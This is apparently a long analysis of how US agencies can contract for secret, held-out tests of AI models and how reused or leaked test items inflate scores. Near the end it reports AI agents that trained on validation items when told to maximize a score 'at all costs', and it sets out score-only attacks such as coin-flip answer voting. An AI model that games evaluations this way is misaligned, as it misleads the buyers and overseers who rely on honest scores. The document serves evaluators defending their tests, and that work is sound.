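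M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency has renewed or extended since then. It doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies, to AI that is part of a national security system, or to common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

Much of what the Department of Defense buys therefore falls outside the memorandum. The department has its own documents on testing AI-enabled systems, including a December 2024 manual on operational testing (DoDM 5000.101), which defense officials must follow, and a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which is advisory. Neither document binds a vendor by itself, so a program office that wants to test a contractor's model on data the contractor has never seen must put that in the contract, subject to the data-rights rules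 described above.

Agencies are still learning how to buy AI. In January 2026, GAO recommended that four large buyers, including the Department of Defense and GSA, collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

### Three versions of one clause

A memorandum to agencies affects vendors only when someone turns it into contract terms. GSA has tried to do this for many agencies at once with clause 552.239-7001. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. In June GSA asked for comments on a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which covered only large language models.

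The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before completing a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

The final clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It would cover the appeals system but not a conventional image classifier that assesses building damage from satellite photographs. M-25-22 would still apply to the agency buying the classifier.

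The clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through licenses, which is especially useful for agencies buying commercial models. The government's right to test should therefore override a ban on benchmarking in the vendor's terms of service.

### Whether test questions are government data

The clause's strongest protections apply to "Government Data," which almost certainly includes test questions. In the March draft, the category covers prompts, queries and documents submitted "by or on behalf of the Government," which would cover questions from an outside evaluator. GSA also listed the benchmarks, test data and methods that the government uses in its assessments. That addition matters for the answer key because nobody submits the key to the model.

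The June draft kept prompts in the definition of inputs but, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), excluded "background intellectual property" and information that predates the contract. GSA presumably meant the contractor's own material. But a careful agency writes its test before it signs the contract, so the exclusion, read literally, could also cover the test. The Wiley alert's list of notable changes to the definitions doesn't mention inputs, so both the coverage of prompts and the exclusion probably remain in the final clause.

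The March draft barred contractors from using Government Data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve AI models, and the June draft kept the ban. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) noted that the June version would also stop contractors from passing the data to unauthorized parties. Will's summary of the main changes in the final clause mentions no retreat from the training ban, which suggests that the ban survived.

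The ban leaves a gap for testing because Government Data includes both the agency's case files and its test items. An agency might well pay a vendor to fine-tune a model on 50,000 old appeals but want the 1,000 test items kept out of training. The March draft allows such fine-tuning, since it lets the contractor use Government Data to perform the contract and gives the government ownership of any resulting custom model. But if the contract calls all the files Government Data and permits fine-tuning, the vendor may not know which ones it must not train on.

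The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to loosen the ban. It wanted contractors to be allowed to use a model's inputs and outputs to improve their services if the use benefited only the government, or if it neither identified the government nor disclosed its confidential information. That might be a reasonable compromise on privacy, but it would not protect a held-out test, because a model can learn the ruling from an appeal just as well with the names removed.

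The Business Software Alliance also said that what users type can end up in a provider's usage logs, which providers keep for security and compliance. A test run through hosted access may therefore leave copies of its questions in logs that nobody thinks of as training data. The Alliance added that removing particular items from a model after training is not technically feasible. If that is right, an agency can't cure a breach of the training ban by ordering the vendor to remove the test items, and has to write new ones instead.

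### Which companies the clause reaches

Both drafts tried to cover the upstream developer, which may not know that its model is supporting a federal contract, as Jenner & Block pointed out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, objected that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model. It said these contractors can't make the developer disclose information it withholds from all its customers, or stop the developer's staff from reviewing what users submit.

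GSA's final clause attaches the obligations to the data. A contractor has to pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the model. Will quotes an Nvidia executive who had written over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

That rule is sensible for keeping a test secret, because whoever hosts the appeals model receives the test questions and so has to accept the clause. It is much less helpful for training records. An upstream developer that licensed its weights to the vendor holds those records, but may fall outside the clause if it has never seen a government file.

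The provisions on documentation don't fill this gap. The March draft entitled the government to "existing commercial documentation," such as the summary that many developers publish with a model, but didn't require anyone to record what went into training. The final clause defines a "fully open" model as one whose weights, code, and training, validation and testing datasets are all public. An evaluator could search such a model's training data directly for test items. But the clause uses this definition to relax its rules on foreign control, and it doesn't require agencies to prefer fully open models.

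The Business Software Alliance warned in its comments that even a willing vendor may struggle to trace which earlier models its model was built from. Developers routinely fine-tune an existing model or distill it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. Traces of the original can remain in the new weights without being documented anywhere. The group was arguing against restrictions on foreign components, but its point also applies to contamination. If the original model trained on the test items, models derived from it may have learned the answers even though their own training records would not show those items.

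### Tests the vendor cannot see

The March draft let the government test the deployed system "at any time using its own benchmarks." The contractor had to provide the tools for running those tests automatically, and the government did not have to disclose its test data or methods. These terms were close to the best a clause can offer for held-out testing without access to the model's weights.

By June GSA had added an exception. According to the Business Software Alliance, the government could still withhold its data and methods unless it took an adverse action. GSA presumably wanted to be fair, since a company that loses business over a test will want to see it. But the exception means an agency could lose its test items by failing a vendor. If the agency drops the appeals model for scoring 65% and then has to hand over the 1,000 appeals, it can't use them to test the vendor's next version,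 and other vendors may get them too.

The final clause keeps the right to run the tests, which *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes as a right to run automated benchmarks against the system as deployed and configured for its users. The contractor now has to make only "best efforts" to provide the tools and interfaces, a weaker obligation than in March. Neither Zava nor Will reports whether the government may still withhold its benchmarks, or whether the clause still lists benchmarks as Government Data. Both points are worth checking in paragraph (j) of any contract that includes the clause, because the final version may have dropped the March protections.

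Testing the production system has an advantage over testing a demonstration copy, because the evaluator's questions go through the same system as everyone else's. But they could still get special treatment, because a thousand appeals from one account in one afternoon look like a test.

Another part of the final clause may help with contamination during the test. For systems that take several steps to answer, the contractor must make available a summary of the recorded actions, including which model handled the request and what sources it retrieved. An evaluator could use these summaries to see whether the appeals model had looked up a ruling on the tribunal's website. The contractor only has to summarize what the system records. Zava suggests pulling one summary during a pilot to see what is missing.

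Undisclosed tests drew some of the industry's sharpest criticism. The Business Software Alliance argued that companies can't build a product to meet a standard they aren't allowed to see, and that different agencies would inevitably reach inconsistent results. The June draft put no limits on the scope, frequency or method of testing. The group wanted agencies to rely on publicly documented benchmarks, give reasonable notice, and test less often. It also said GSA had ignored M-25-22's "direction" to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate. This overstates the memorandum, under which agencies "may" allow vendor testing but don't have to.

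Vendors can tune their models to a public benchmark, either on purpose or by picking up the items from the web. Advance notice of a test is also a problem, because the host then knows exactly when to have its best model running.

Still, the industry has a point about standards, and an agency can disclose those without revealing the test items. It can tell bidders that the appeals model must give the correct ruling in 72% of unseen cases, that the tribunal's own decisions determine the correct ruling, and that the test has 1,000 items. A vendor can build to that specification without seeing any of the test appeals.

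This is harder with some of the things the government wants to measure. Under the clause, it may assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, which could include accuracy on benefits appeals. But in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, admitted that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Because the term is undefined, a vendor that fails a secret test for it has good reason to complain.

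The consequences of failing also changed over the summer. Under the June draft, the government could suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with its performance problems. The final clause allows suspension at any time, as Will reports, and caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. A power to suspend without giving reasons might let an agency act on a bad score without putting the test in evidence. But if the agency ends the contract for cause and the contractor sues, the contractor's lawyers will ask for the test items.

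### When the vendor changes the model

Both the March draft and the final clause require the contractor, before discontinuing or replacing a model, to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The overlap is at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft did not define "major" or "minor", so a vendor could have called a large update minor and halved the time for testing.

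Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test of 1,000 appeals through a new model, but very little time to write 1,000 new appeals and have experts agree on the answers. The clause therefore favors agencies that have unused items in storage or are willing to reuse old ones.

The overlap is less secure when the upstream developer decides the date. In that case, Zava explains, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the developer, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. The March draft had no such exception. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30, 61 days later. A reseller that took all five business days to pass this on would have left its customer with 54 days' notice.

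That would usually be enough time, but according to the same source, OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down on the day Anthropic's model retired. An agency that had built its test on those tools would have had to rebuild the test while using it.

The clause gives the agency a chance to find out whether the successor is worse, but apparently no right to keep the old model if it is. M-25-22 encourages agencies to ask for that right, but an agency would need a separate term to get it. Without one, its main remedy is to suspend the system, which leaves it with a backlog of appeals and no model.

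Many changes happen without a new version. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that vendors update AI services continuously. It objected that the June draft's requirement of 30 days' written notice for material changes could delay urgent security patches. Under the final clause, a contractor must report a material change within seven calendar days of identifying it if the change makes outputs more biased, less accurate or less truthful, or weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. The notice must describe the change, its purpose and how the contractor evaluated it.

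Contamination would not trigger this rule because it makes a model look better. If 120 test appeals leak into a fine-tuning set, the vendor sees no loss of accuracy and doesn't have to send a notice, and the agency may mistake the higher score for a real improvement. An agency that wants to know whether a model has changed needs notice of every change to the weights, whatever its apparent effect.

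According to Zava, the final clause requires the contractor, when the contract ends, to permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights and caches, and to document the deletion in writing. This should remove the agency's test questions from the vendor's systems. It would also destroy the fine-tuned model, which may be the best evidence if the agency later suspects that the vendor trained on the test. The agency can prevent this by giving other instructions in writing, but it has to do so before the deletion.

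### Model clauses elsewhere

The European Union and Australia publish optional model AI clauses that public buyers can adapt for their own contracts. GSA's clause is mandatory for the contracts it covers.

The European clauses for high-risk systems follow the EU's AI Act, which classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide eligibility for benefits. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market. "Independent" means separate from the data that trained the system, so a developer can meet this definition with test data that it collected, stored and scored itself. M-25-22 sets a higher standard by advising agencies to keep the data where the vendor can't access it.

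The European approach is stronger on training records. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe the training data in its technical documentation, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it. A general description won't show whether 120 particular appeals were in the training set, but it could show that the provider had collected the tribunal's published rulings. The Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but retraining a model doesn't always count as one.

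The table compares how these texts treat the matters that an independent test depends on.

| Text | Test secrecy | Weights | Training records | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-22 (Vought) | Agency must use its own data, which "should" be inaccessible to the vendor | No right of access; suggests rights to models made under the contract | Encourages documentation in general | Encourages testing before deployment, or a return to the old version |
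| March draft of the clause (GSA) | Benchmarks are Government Data, and the government need not disclose them | Government owns custom models; vendor keeps the base model | Existing documentation on request | Reasonable effort to provide a 30- or 15-day overlap |
| Final clause (Zava; Will) | Government may run its own tests; neither account mentions a right to withhold them | Vendor deletes fine-tuned weights at the end unless told otherwise | Neither account mentions a duty to list training data | Same overlap, but only best efforts if a third party sets the date |
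| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test data separate from training data, but the developer may hold both | No right of access for buyers | Description of the training data and its origin | New assessment after a substantial modification |

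## How often the same test can be reused as a model is retrained

An agency that has 30 days to check a new model and no unused test items in storage will probably run its old test again. Suppose the appeals model scores 70% and fails. The vendor learns the score, retrains the model and resubmits it for testing on the same 1,000 appeals, and does this several times. The vendor keeps the changes that raise the score, but some of them help only on those 1,000 appeals. The score can then rise faster than the model's true accuracy, even though no test item has leaked.

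Adaptive reuse means testing successive versions of a model on the same items when earlier results influenced the later versions. Unlike training on leaked items, it leaves nothing in the training data for an evaluator to find. How much it damages the test depends mostly on how much the vendor learns from each round.

### Models finished before the test

In the easiest case, the vendor finishes one model before anyone runs the test, and the test items are a random sample of the appeals the system will handle. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far chance can push the score from the true accuracy. With n items, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most

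2 exp(−2nε²).

Now suppose the vendor finishes k models before the first test. The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk the agency is willing to take, and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 items and a 5% risk, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points for one model and 5.8 for twenty. Extra models widen the margin only slightly because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of models.

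These margins are worst-case limits, and most errors are smaller. But an agency that has tested twenty versions and wants this level of assurance that a model's true accuracy is at least 72% has to require a score of 77.8%.

Repeated attempts make a weak model more likely to pass, even if the vendor learns nothing from them. The appeals model, at 70% true accuracy, had a 9% chance of passing a clean test by luck. If twenty such versions made unrelated mistakes, the chance of at least one passing would be more than 80%. Versions of the same model usually share many of their mistakes, so the real chance would be lower.

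### An attack that needs only the scores

The formula no longer applies once the vendor sees scores, because the later models depend on the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much difference this can make with an attack that uses no knowledge of the subject at all. If every appeal has two possible rulings, it works like this:

1. Submit k answer sheets, each filled in by coin flips.
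2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%.
3. On each appeal, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

On 1,000 appeals, a coin-flip sheet typically scores a little over one point away from 50%, so each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance on these appeals. A majority vote adds up these small advantages, while the random errors tend to cancel. With k sheets and n appeals, the final sheet's advantage is of order √(k/n). It would score roughly 53% with twenty sheets and 64% with 400, but would still be right only half the time on new appeals. For models finished in advance, the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k.

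A vendor could run a similar attack without anyone reading the test items. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated one on four language-model benchmarks. They built routers, which send each question to one of two models according to a random rule. They chose the rules before using the test items, then combined the ones that scored well.

The gap between scores on reused and fresh test items was larger when the attacker received more feedback. When only new record scores were released, the 90th-percentile gap for each benchmark averaged 4.1 points. The average was 8.4 points when the benchmark also released task-by-task results for any router that no earlier router had beaten on every task. An agency that reports accuracy separately for housing, disability and pension appeals therefore reveals more about its test than one that reports a single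 number. But the attacks used thousands of submissions, and a vendor that retrains every few months will make far fewer.

An analyst can also produce a misleading score without attacking the test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to any of them, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out data.

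### Pass or fail

The evaluator can limit the damage by telling the vendor less. Suppose it reports only "pass" or "fail" in each of twenty rounds. The vendor finishes the first model before any testing, so there is only one possible first model. The second model depends on one result, so there are two possibilities for it, then four for the third, and so on up to 2¹⁹ for the twentieth. The total is 1,048,575 possible models, and someone who knew how the vendor would respond to each result could list them all before testing began. The earlier formula therefore applies with k = 1,048,575, which gives a margin of about 9.4 points.

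If testing on these items stops at the first pass, the number of possible models is much smaller. The vendor can submit a fifth model only if the first four failed, so only one history is possible before each round. That leaves twenty possible models, and the margin returns to 5.8 points.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) builds this method of counting into software that tests each new version of a model and warns the user when the test set is used up. The software can also stop at the first failure, which suits a model already in service. An agency could combine the two rules by keeping the same items until a model passes, and then until an update fails. Before round t there are t possible histories, depending on when, if ever, the first pass came, so twenty rounds allow 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 possible models.

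| What the vendor learns | Possible models | Margin with 1,000 items | Items needed for a 2-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, tested once | 1 | 4.3 points | 4,600 |
| Twenty models, no results until the end | 20 | 5.8 points | 8,400 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 5.8 points | 8,400 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first failure after a pass | 210 | 6.7 points | 11,300 |
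| Pass or fail for all twenty rounds | 1,048,575 | 9.4 points | 21,900 |
| Score to the nearest 0.1 point for all twenty rounds | about 10⁵⁷ | 26 points | 168,700 |

This kind of limit can be very loose. In the last row, it is a 26-point gain from twenty scores on 1,000 items. No known attack comes close to that, and twenty answer sheets filled in by coin flip gain about three points. But counting histories can't rule out a better attack.

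Reusing a test can still take far fewer appeals than writing a new one for each model. Guaranteeing a 5.8-point margin across all twenty models would take 20,000 appeals with a separate 1,000-item test for each, but about 2,630 with a single reused set if the vendor hears only pass or fail. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labeled items reasonable for 32 tests, but they assume an engineer can label an item in two seconds. Experts might need an hour to agree on the right ruling in a benefits appeal.

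These margins depend on assumptions that are easily broken in a procurement. The test items have to be a random sample of the cases the system will handle, so a change in benefits law could make the test misleading even if nobody has reused it. The agency also has to set the pass mark, the number of rounds and the stopping rule before testing starts.

Most importantly, the vendor must learn nothing else about the items. A remark that the model "struggled with disability cases" is extra feedback, and so is a list of wrong answers. With hosted access, the host may have all 1,000 questions after the first round, in which case the pass-or-fail margins no longer apply. Keeping results secret until the end is also hard, because the vendor can work out whether its model passed from whether it gets paid.

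### The reusable holdout

A bare "fail" gives an honest vendor little help in improving its model. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout that can return numbers as well. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the held-out score with a score on data the vendor already has:

1. The evaluator scores the model on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the evaluator reports the training score. The vendor learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
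3. If they differ by more, the evaluator reports the held-out score with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the vendor gets new information about the held-out data mainly when its model has overfitted, and added noise hides the contribution of any single item. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until overfitted models exhaust the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as few of those questions count against the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data.

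However, the proof's formula requires about 4.5 million items for twenty questions, a 5-point tolerance, a 5% risk and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use, and in their simulation a 4-point threshold worked well with 10,000 held-out cases. But the formal guarantee does not cover the looser settings, so an agency that uses them is relying on a simulation.

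A general language model may also have no training score to compare, because the vendor never trained it on benefits appeals. The agency could release some practice appeals to provide one. Dwork and colleagues note that any other initial estimate of accuracy would also work, so the vendor could submit its own prediction for the evaluator to confirm or correct.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. The organizer chooses a step size, say two points, and records the best score it has released. If a new model beats that score by more than the step, the organizer releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This hides most of the small random gains that the coin-flip attack depends on.

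Whatever strategy the competitors use, the Ladder guarantees with high probability that the best released score is within a margin of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far, where k is the number of rounds and n is the number of test items. The margin grows very slowly with the number of rounds, but for 1,000 items and twenty rounds the formula already guarantees no better than about 30 points, even with the best choice of step size. Pass-or-fail feedback guarantees 9.4 points in the same setting. The Ladder does better over long competitions, since after 2,000 rounds its margin would be about 36 points and the pass-or-fail margin would be over 80.

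Neither margin would be much use to a buyer, but the Ladder performed far better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, using a statistical test of whether the improvement could be noise. When they adapted the coin-flip attack to the Ladder, it produced only a small bias. When they reran 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the Ladder's rankings were very close to the originals.

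The main drawback for a buyer is that the Ladder's scores don't show when a model gets worse. If an update drops the appeals model from 74% to 69%, the vendor sees the old score again. The evaluator can still tell the agency privately, but if the agency then blocks the update, the vendor learns something the Ladder was supposed to hide.

Later work found other weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the number of accounts one participant holds. Vendors wouldn't normally have several accounts, but two resellers of the same upstream model could have the same effect by passing their results to its developer.

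Vendors may object that they can't improve a model with so little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) provide some evidence against this. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. In one condition the agents saw numerical scores, and in the other they got one bit of feedback, which was whether each new model had beaten the best one so far. The agents with one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on fresh data. On the five classification tasks, their scores on the reused data were within 1.9 points of their scores on fresh data. However, the agents had plenty of training data for each task, and a vendor with no sample appeals would find a one-bit answer less useful.

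### What has happened to heavily reused tests

Two studies from 2019 found that popular benchmarks had not become useless after years of reuse, although the theory suggests they should have. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and tested models from across that period.

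Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models stayed in almost the same order. If overfitting from reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had had more chances to adapt to the old tests. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

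*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoided that complication by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle splits each test set in two, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, and even among the top entries, any overfitting typically inflated the public score by less than one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also found that public and private scores generally move together.

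Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable at all. This is the best argument against the precautions described above. If reuse normally inflates scores by less than a point, an agency might do better to spend its money on making the test realistic.

These results have several possible explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so testing many of them is less like making many independent guesses. It also cites evidence that tests are harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only pay attention to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to their own results.

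Some of this protection would be weaker for the appeals test, which has few possible rulings and only 1,000 items. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier study that often found worse performance on test data than on validation data, especially in datasets of around 1,000 observations or fewer.

### A vendor paid to pass

Kaggle's competitors also had a good reason not to overfit to the public score, because the prize depended on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team in a physics contest adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. A vendor in a repeated acceptance test has the opposite incentive, because its payment depends on its score on the reused items.

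AI developers have used repeated testing to their advantage when the rules allowed it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale, and experiments on the real site confirmed that the practice helped. Selecting among finished models is a milder problem than retraining a model between tests, but the developers' willingness to do it is relevant to both.

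In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues told AI agents to maximize the validation score "at all costs" and gave them access to the validation items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Often the agents had trained on the validation items. The same kind of agent showed no such overfitting when the items were secret and it saw only its scores, but in that condition it had not been told to maximize the score at all costs. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference came from the instructions and how much from the access.

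Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, the most direct recent measurement of selection on a test set. Choosing the best of thirty random settings on the test set, instead of on separate validation data, raised the average test score by between 0.08 and 2.81 points, depending on the model and the task. When every model had this advantage, the rankings barely changed.

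Stable rankings are less reassuring for a buyer than for a leaderboard. An agency with a pass mark of 72% needs an accurate score, because two extra points would be enough to pass a model that is really 70% accurate. Rankings were also much less reliable when only one model had the advantage, with 18 of the 40 models overtaking a rival. An agency would face a similar problem if it compared its current vendor, which has had years of results on the same test, with a new bidder that has had none. Random search is also a weak form of adaptive reuse, as Fregonara and colleagues point out, because it chooses each new setting without using the earlier scores, whereas a determined vendor would use them.

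Evidence from other settings suggests that a vendor retraining in good faith would probably gain no more than two or three points from twenty rounds on the same 1,000 secret appeals. This is a guess, because no published study appears to have followed a vendor through repeated acceptance tests on private items. The pass-or-fail margins are wider but don't depend on the vendor's good faith. An agency that can't accept a 9.4-point margin can stop at the first pass, write more items, or set the pass mark high enough to allow for the error.

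## Experiments that put test items into training data

The estimate of two or three points assumes that the test items stay secret. If they get into the training data, the model's score on them might not change measurably, or it might rise by more than 50 points. Researchers measure the effect by training two models that are as alike as possible, except that only one has the test items in its training data. An agency can't do this with a model it buys, because nobody has trained a matching model without the test items.

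### Answers a model could not work out

Ordinary test questions make it hard to separate what a model memorized from what it could have worked out anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,048 small programming tasks with arbitrary answers. Each task leaves one value blank, such as a threshold in a database query, and offers four candidates. A private list determines which one is right, so a model that hasn't trained on the list can only guess and should score about 25%.

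The tasks were either database queries or Python programs. Singh split each kind in half and fine-tuned two adapters per model, one on the answers to each half. Every task could then be scored with one adapter that had been trained on its answer and one that hadn't. The training data included each answer in two formats, 32 times each. Singh also tested paraphrased tasks and restructured ones, in which the names of the data fields had changed. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the original wording. Model names often include the number of weights, so Mistral 7B has about 7 billion.

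| Model and task | Original wording | Paraphrased | Restructured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python programs | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python programs | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Exposure raised the score in every case, but by less than the 75 points that perfect recall would have added. The larger model gained more on one kind of task and less on the other. The intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs, because Singh trained each adapter only once. The gains also depend on settings that Singh fixed in advance, including how strongly the adapter affects the model. An evaluator therefore can't subtract these gains from a vendor's score as a standard correction.

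### More copies, larger models

Other experiments add real benchmark questions to pre-training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights on text that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and varied how many times the questions appeared. They kept another 10,000 questions out of training for comparison.

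Their results can refine the appeals example. The earlier formula assumed that the model gets every leaked item right. If it gets right only a share r of the leaked items it would otherwise have missed, the expected score is

a + f·r(1 − a).

In the 1.6-billion-weight model, four copies raised accuracy from 52.1% to 67.6%. That is 15.5 of a possible 47.9 points, so r is about 0.32. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to an appeals model with 70% true accuracy and 120 leaked items out of 1,000.

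| Copies in training | Accuracy on the benchmark questions | Share of missed questions recovered (r) | Expected score on the appeals test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.1% | 0 | 70.0% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 0.32 | 71.2% |
| 12 | 82.3% | 0.63 | 72.3% |
| 144 | 95.4% | 0.90 | 73.3% |

On these figures, about a dozen copies of the leaked appeals would lift the expected score above the 72% pass mark. A single copy has much less effect. Bordt and colleagues often saw differences of one or two points, within their margin of error, and estimated that the gain could reach about three points in a model with 774 million weights.

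Larger models gain more from the same exposure to test items. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), four copies of each item added about 5 points for a model with 124 million weights and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Training on more data reduces the gain. A common rule of thumb, named after the Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. For the 124-million-weight model, twelve copies added 18 points when the team trained it on twice that amount, but had no measurable effect at fifteen times that amount.

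In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale. They trained matched models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with between 0 and 256 copies of each planted item. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The larger models memorized items from fewer copies, and training on more data weakened memorization.

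Models need more copies of a test to memorize it when they have to write out solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored little better than models trained without the test, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum. The team trained only one model for each setting, so it couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

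Long solutions are harder to recite because the model can stray from the memorized text at any token. If it has a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Choosing tokens more randomly also disrupts recitation. In one comparison, this cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated models by about two. But the clean models solved almost none of the problems even without the added randomness, so the comparison provides little evidence of how it would affect a capable model.

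An appeals test that requires only the ruling is closer to a multiple-choice benchmark, because the model needs to have memorized just one word per case. Requiring written reasons would make recitation harder only if the evaluator also scored them.

### Test items in other words

In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed that text-matching filters could miss paraphrased and translated test items, and that a model trained on those items could still overfit the benchmark, as Singh recounts. They used models with up to 13 billion weights.

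Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test items. A semantic duplicate states the same problem in different words, or a more general problem that covers it. The researchers found at least one for every problem in one programming benchmark, MBPP, and for 76% of the problems in another. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

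The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. This resembles the distributional contamination described earlier, in which a model learns the patterns of one test without improving at the wider task.

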